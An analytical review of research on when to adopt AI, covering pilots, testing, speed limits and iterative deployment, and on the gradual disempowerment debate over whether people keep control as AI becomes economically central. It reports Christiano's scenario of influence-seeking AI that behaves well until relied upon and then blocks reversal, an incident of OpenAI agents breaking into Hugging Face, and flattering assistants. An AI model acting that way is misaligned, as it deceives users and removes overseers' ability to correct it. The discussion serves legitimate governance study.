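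Without intervention, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that widespread AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on using AI would delay every sector without changing the order. A regulator can change the order by keeping AI out of the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors decide when to adopt it. To do this, the regulator needs only a rough idea of where the damage would be greatest. The EU's AI Act also separates high-risk uses from others, but it mostly sets conditions on high-risk uses instead of delaying them.

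### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption and reaches a very different result. In this model, people discover harm only by using the technology. The chance that they discover it equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology in the first of two periods.

Let *b* be the benefit of full use per period, *d* the damage per period if the technology is harmful, *μ* the chance that it is, and *δ* the weight given to the second period. If people can undo adoption, full use from the start is best when

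*μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

(The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its derivation gives a plus.) Suppose *b* is 10, *d* is 50 and *δ* is 0.9. A regulator who could learn nothing from use would allow the technology only if the chance of harm were below 20%. One who can learn from use should allow it up to 32%, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful.

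The best choice in this version is always full use or none. A pilot at one-tenth scale would reveal the harm only 10% of the time, so in the earlier example the pilot plan would be worth −$2.75 million.

Partial use makes sense when adoption can't be undone. With the same numbers, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 15% should start at about 73% of full use, and one who puts it at 21% should start at about 47%. If neither expected to learn more, the first would allow full use and the second would allow none. The prospect of learning therefore makes an optimist more cautious and can make a mild pessimist bolder.

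Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, where the test resembles real use. But he doubts that such tests can show how people will react to a technology and to one another. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

An AI system becomes harder to drop as staff lose practice, so whether people can undo adoption may change over time. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, and Gans treats adoption as either reversible or not. Learning by use is least risky early on, while the system is still easy to drop, provided the harm also shows early. Gradual loss of skill doesn't show early, so it fits neither model well.

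### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a developer who can first release a system to a limited number of users. If *m* people take part, the chance of learning how harmful the system is equals

(*m*/*κ*)^*α*,

where *κ* is the number of users needed to be certain of learning it, and *α* is below 1, so the first testers add the most. If *α* is 0.5 and *κ* is one million, 10,000 testers give a 10% chance and 250,000 give a 50% chance. If *κ* is 100 million, 10,000 testers give a chance of only 1%.

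This formula explains much of the disagreement over pilots. Gans in effect sets *α* to 1 and *κ* to the whole population, so a small test is worth little. With a lower *α* or a much smaller *κ*, a small test can reveal a great deal while doing little harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than society and that a regulator cannot observe what they believe. This weakens the usual remedy of making a firm pay for the harm it causes, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too widely. A tax set in advance would have to correct for that optimism, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. The regulator does best to require a limited test when the risk is uncertain enough, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. If nobody can undo a release, the results come too late, and the regulator can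 only allow or forbid the system at the start.

In an earlier version of the paper, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) found that testing or approval alone was not enough, and favoured mandatory testing combined with liability. Their conclusion changed within three years, which is a reason not to treat either model as a finished plan for regulation.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that nobody can scale a technology back, and that people learn about it both by using it and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear however many people are exposed. They propose limiting how far a firm may expand in each period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or how willing it is to take risks. The firm in their model is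 more willing to take risks than society, so if it chooses to expand more slowly than the limit allows, society gains from the delay too.

| How people learn of harm | Can they undo adoption? | Best policy in the model |
|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Not always | Start slowly, and keep the most dangerous sectors out longest |
| By use, in proportion to its scale | Yes | Full use at once, unless harm is too likely |
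| By use, in proportion to its scale | No | Partial use first, unless harm is very unlikely or too likely |
| By a limited test | Yes | Test if the risk is uncertain, then approve or withdraw |
| By a limited test | No | Allow or forbid at the start |
| By both use and waiting | No | Limit growth in each period |

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set and enforce it. For AI, it is also unclear what to limit. A cap on the number of users would not stop a developer from letting the same users' agents spend money without asking.

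They also judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems had been premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows how quickly a judgement based on the absence of harm can go out of date, though it does not prove the letter right.

### The cost of waiting

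A pilot can cost more than it saves even if it always reveals the danger. In the two-period example, the pilot gives up $9 million whenever the technology is safe. If the chance of harm were 5% instead of 10%, full use at once would be worth $12.5 million, compared with $9.75 million for the pilot plan. The two plans are worth the same when the chance of harm is 7.2%.

Self-driving taxis illustrate what people can lose by waiting. Waymo estimates that its cars have had about 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same miles, though it cannot yet show that they cause fewer deaths. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until Waymo could show this, and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 55 more of these crashes by that estimate. The real number would probably be lower, because Waymo's cars drive many empty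 miles that nobody would otherwise have driven.

Caution can also discourage invention. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost, since some of the missing implants might have been useless or dangerous. But patients who would have benefited from a missing implant cannot complain about it, so regulators hear much less about the harm from delay than about accidents.

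### The argument over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, studies how people use it, and applies what it learns to the next one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and to work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. Sam Altman, quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, considers the risks real but thinks the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn".

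This argument depends on each system being a good guide to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts AI advancing in one sudden leap with AI advancing continuously. A developer who expects a leap has to treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now believes that progress is continuous and that using current systems is therefore the way to make later ones safe.

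OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) offers some evidence for this. It describes a model that the company built for long tasks and first tried in limited internal use, where it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. Because OpenAI found these failures without releasing the model to the public, the episode supports starting small more than it supports releasing widely.

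Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objects to where the company puts the burden of proof. In his view, *How we think about safety and alignment* favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The two-period example supports his concern. The pilot is worth running even though the technology is 90% likely to be safe, but a developer who waited for proof of danger would skip it.

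In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz challenges the assumption that AI will remain a tool. Iterative deployment works only if people can correct or withdraw a system once they see what is wrong with it. He doubts they will be able to do this with AI systems capable enough to act as independent participants in the economy.

Competition can shorten the stages even if every developer sees their value. Suppose the firm in the two-period example had to pay for all the damage it caused. It would still prefer the pilot, worth $8.5 million, to an immediate full launch, worth $5 million. Now suppose a rival launches at full scale and takes half of the second-period gain from any firm still running a pilot. The pilot is then worth only $4 million, so the firm launches at once. Better safeguards may explain some of the shortening of partner stages during 2026,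 but developers also have an incentive to hurry. None of the economic models above includes rival developers. A limit that applied to all developers would remove the penalty for waiting.

Other harms come from many systems interacting, as when trading algorithms drove down share prices in May 2010. These harms are hard to find in a pilot because the number of possible pairs of agents grows with the square of the number of agents. A pilot with a tenth of the agents has about a hundredth of the pairs. If interactions between pairs would cause 100 accidents at full scale, the pilot would have about one on average, and a 37% chance of none.

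A pilot can reveal more of these harms if everyone in one place uses the system. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Developers usually open access by subscription plan or to selected partners, which spreads the first users thinly across the economy. If every school in one district adopted an AI tutor, researchers could also see how teachers change their exams and how students respond to one another. They still could not see how nationwide adoption of AI affects wages or elections.

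When no affordable pilot would reveal a harm, it may be better to limit the damage, as trading pauses do. If a safeguard halved the damage in the two-period example to $75 million, immediate full use would be worth $12.5 million, more than the $9.25 million from a pilot that always revealed the harm.

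## Whether people keep control when AI becomes economically central

Pilot projects, growth limits and safeguards help only if people can still change course when they discover a problem. Some researchers expect people to lose that ability gradually as AI becomes central to the economy, even if no AI system disobeys an instruction. Their critics think owners, voters, courts and customers will keep it.

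People can depend on AI without losing control of it, just as a city's government can regulate the power company even though the city cannot do without electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to permanent catastrophe, does not count dependence or temporary delegation as disempowerment. Under its definition, people are disempowered only if they permanently lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how society uses AI.

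### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control through many small and individually sensible decisions. They start from the idea that large institutions serve people fairly well partly because the institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and by the figures they cite, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so firms need people as both customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that ruins its followers loses the people who would spread it.

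People can deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people may matter even more, and that this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, workers would have few tasks left to move to.

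Competition would then push firms to replace people with AI, much as it can push them to skip costly checks. Employers also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for software. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer skilled workers and makes AI more necessary. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

Losses of control in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Repairing one loss can also make another worse. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it as it stops needing their taxes.

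People might still live well for a long time. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people direct falls from 100% to 20%. They would then spend twice as much as before, but four-fifths of all spending would go to purposes they did not choose. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

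### How the argument extends "What failure looks like"

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than those that are hard to measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime, for example, could succeed by suppressing complaints. People would correct such failures at first, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to understand.

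Christiano also feared that training could produce AI systems that seek influence. These systems would behave well while that helped them, and stop once so much depended on them that people could not recover if many failed together. He thought people might become alarmed too late, because a society that deals well with small failures may never have a medium-sized one. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. He argued that people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the AI employees could stop them from reversing the change.

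Christiano described what happens if developers fail at alignment, which here means making AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every system follows its instructions, because the firms and governments giving the instructions would have less reason to care about people. Their critics mostly dispute this claim.

### Whether institutions serve only the people they need

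The closest real-world comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of from taxing their citizens. Goemans and colleagues claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because the state has no reason to look after them. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say in government.

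Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. For AI, this suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter more than where the money comes from.

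Pensioners are another reason to doubt that influence requires work. They no longer work, but in many democracies they vote in large numbers and receive a large part of public spending. But their example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked, because today's pensioners rely on a government that still needs their adult children to work.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), questions whether people were ever in control. He points out that any one person is almost powerless against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit individuals. He expects AI systems to be similarly divided, with American and Chinese systems unlikely to collude, so he expects checks and balances to last. His point about collusion applies better to an AI revolt than to gradual disempowerment, which requires no coordination among AI systems. But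 his broader point still matters, because competition among many owners and systems would make it harder for any one to dominate.

### Ownership without wages

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Tom Davidson, a researcher on the effects of advanced AI, is one of the most detailed critiques. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that somebody still owns the companies, data centres and land. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among copies may drive those down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax the rest.

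By this reasoning, humanity as a whole keeps its income, but most individuals may not. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth. If 1,000 people had a total income of $100 million, divided the way that wealth is today, the poorer 500 would average $5,000 each and the richer 500 would average $195,000. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. His rough guess is that if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

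Kulveit replies that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who lives entirely on investments can lose everything in one change of law, while a worker who loses savings can still earn a wage. A co-author added that most people could not legally buy shares in the leading AI companies. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which weakens this objection, but people without savings still can't buy shares.

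Ownership also may not bring much influence. Kulveit gives the example of the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament executed Charles I, and later kings gave way partly because they feared the same. This history supports the idea that people can keep formal power after losing real influence, but it is poor evidence that the loss would go unnoticed.

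### Competition, customers and truthful assistants

A firm that ignores its customers loses them, so people have a check on firms even if they do no work there. But this check depends on customers having money. If most sales are between companies run by AI, a firm can do well without pleasing any household.

Competition does not necessarily favour firms that give up human control. Suppose half the economy consists of firms that keep human review and grow by 3% a year, while the other half skip it and grow by 5%. After 20 years the reviewing firms' share falls from 50% to about 40%, and after 50 years to 28%. But if the costs of liability for mistakes cut the other firms' growth from 5% to 2%, the reviewing firms' share rises instead. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore relies on governments failing to impose such costs, which could happen if the fastest-growing firms also have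 the most influence over law.

Aligned AI assistants could help people resist losing control. Davidson imagines every citizen having an assistant that represents their political interests and warns them truthfully about where a policy leads. He finds it hard to see how the few people in charge of the leading governments and companies could lose power if each had such an adviser. They would also be few enough to make a deal. His critics reply that leaders already ignore good advice, and that some might knowingly accept a bargain that leaves them rich for life and AI in charge afterwards.

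People may also prefer an assistant that flatters them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could make it worse at protecting people's interests. The paper links this to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts what the teams produce, more of the economy's work could come to reflect values the people do not hold.

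The paper does not treat deference to AI as harmful in itself. Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. The disagreement is partly about whether people should keep the ability to change their minds. Someone who cares only about good results can accept a permanent handover to a wise system, while someone who also values that ability would insist on being able to take the decisions back.

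### Control through ordinary institutions

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out social conflict. He says they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so in them society drifts towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and others to organise against them, before the technology is anywhere near its limits. The Hollywood writers' contract and local opposition to data centres are early examples.

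This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But they give little evidence on how strong resistance would be. Jedlička shows only that the future could branch or reverse instead of declining steadily, not that conflict would end well.

Courts and public inquiries can correct an automated system, though slowly. From 2016, the Australian government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Campaigners, journalists and lawyers fought the scheme for years, and the government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later repaid the money. The method was a simple calculation that people could understand and challenge. A system whose reasoning nobody could follow would be harder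 to challenge, especially if the government could no longer run the service without it.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, offers a theory of how institutions might keep up, in which selection operates both among the people and AI agents inside a firm and among firms. An agent that pursues its own narrow target may do well at the others' expense, but a firm whose rules prevent this may outperform its rivals, so that better rules spread. Harré draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. One of her principles is graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences. A firm could similarly reduce an agent's spending limit after one unexplained payment and withdraw its access after several. The spread of such rules helps people in general only if what makes a firm succeed is also good for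 them, an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", through which AI agents could hold assets and bear liability under a human owner. It responds to the worry that people will lose power by arguing that they will still vote and regulate AI. Those rights are valuable, but the argument assumes that governments will keep responding to voters. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while officials rely on AI to draft, explain and carry out the laws.

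People may also keep control by directing work they no longer do themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, think a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Catalini and colleagues describe a firm in which people set the goal, machines do the work, and people check the result and accept liability for it.

A director can control common errors without checking every decision. If they review 300 of an agent's 5,000 daily decisions, chosen at random, and find no faults, then by the 3/*n* rule they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the decisions are faulty. A sample of this size would still miss most rare errors.

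Catalini and colleagues doubt that the arrangement is stable. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over, and senior staff who record their expertise help to train their own replacements. They warn that without enough capable reviewers, the economy could become "hollow", with high recorded output but less of what people wanted. As a remedy, they suggest letting people build experience quickly in AI-driven simulations. That could train reviewers without slowing real work, if the simulations are realistic enough.

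### What people could measure

Davidson argues that a gradual process gives people time to notice what is happening and respond, so much of the work can wait. Kulveit and colleagues in effect reply that the process may weaken people's ability to respond. People can test both claims only if they track how much influence they have.

| Indicator | Who measures it now | A recent figure | What it can miss |
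|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without human review | Some companies and researchers, for single products or firms | 32% of changes to code at one software company, April 2026 | Approvals people give without reading |
| Time needed to restore manual work | Nobody regularly | None | Whether people could handle the same volume |
| Labour's share of income | National statistics offices | About 54% of US business output outside farming, late 2025 | People who live well from investments |
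| Tax base | Finance ministries | Income tax on individuals is about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third and corporate tax about a tenth | How much of individuals' income comes from investments |

We would learn the most about control from the first two, but their available figures are the poorest. One software company can't represent the whole economy, and no country publishes the share of purchases that software makes without a person's approval. That share should still be zero for OpenAI's dots under the company's current rule, which it can change.

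The labour share is easier to find but harder to interpret. The American figure for late 2025 was the lowest since the series began in 1947, but most of the decline came before generative AI was in wide use, and economists also attribute it to trade and to the growing power of large firms. The American series covers a narrower part of the economy than the 60% figure that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so the six-point gap between them does not measure a fall. Rising wages would not be strong reassurance either, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise in the early stages of automation and collapse before AI can do everything.

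Tax figures show that the US government still depends heavily on people who work, but these figures change slowly and may give a late warning. Kulveit and colleagues want other indicators as well, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the complexity of new laws.

All these figures measure conditions for control, not control itself. A firm could keep both its wage bill and its rate of human review high by paying 100 people to approve decisions they don't read. A more direct measure would be how often people challenge automated decisions, how often they win and how long corrections take. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a government can shut down a three-day-old model, but it would be much harder to shut down a system that hospitals and tax offices had used for ten years.

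### Proposals for keeping control

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports their argument, calls all the known options horrible. Less drastic measures could still preserve some human control while AI expands, but they would have drawbacks.

Organisations can rehearse working without AI. When a cyberattack cut off much of aluminium producer Norsk Hydro's network in 2019, staff ran some plants by hand, and retired workers who knew the old routines came back to help. A firm can't count on such people once they are too old or have forgotten the work. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day and has staff decide 50 of them by hand for practice. At an extra $20 per claim, this costs $250,000 over 250 working days. If the staff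 could decide 100 claims a day in an emergency, a ten-day failure would still leave 9,000 claims waiting, so the office also needs a rule for which claims come first. It could learn from rehearsals how long recovery takes, but it would have to pay for many more staff to preserve its old capacity.

Governments can reserve certain decisions for people, as the EU and some American states have begun to do, or bar AI systems from owning assets. Such limits sacrifice some of the speed and accuracy that made AI attractive. The more a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. A country that acts alone may also fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the countries where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues consider such limits temporary measures that need international agreement. Limits are easiest to justify for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as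 giving AI command of police or soldiers, because people could lose the means to correct later mistakes.

Goemans and colleagues propose that governments tax the tokens AI models process, and that they pass the law before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The revenue could support people who lose their wages. But a government that lived on this tax would depend on AI companies much as a rentier state depends on oil, and might hesitate to restrict AI systems if taxes on them funded its hospitals. The tax would also raise the price of useful work, and firms could avoid it by running open-weight models on their own computers unless the law covered those too.

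Dispersed ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on work. Alaska has invested part of its oil income in a fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. The fund holds more than $100,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000, partly because the state uses much of the fund's earnings for its budget. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. A state dividend is therefore less secure than property people own themselves.

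Davidson suggests giving people the capital directly, with a law that they must invest it and may spend only the returns. After the first transfer, the government would not have to make a new decision about their income each year. But the transfer would have to be very large. At a 5% return, an income of $30,000 a year requires $600,000 per person, which would have to come from current owners or from future growth. People could not use the capital to buy a house or start a business, and a later government could still repeal the law. Shares would also give them little say if fund managers, or the AI systems advising those managers, cast the votes.
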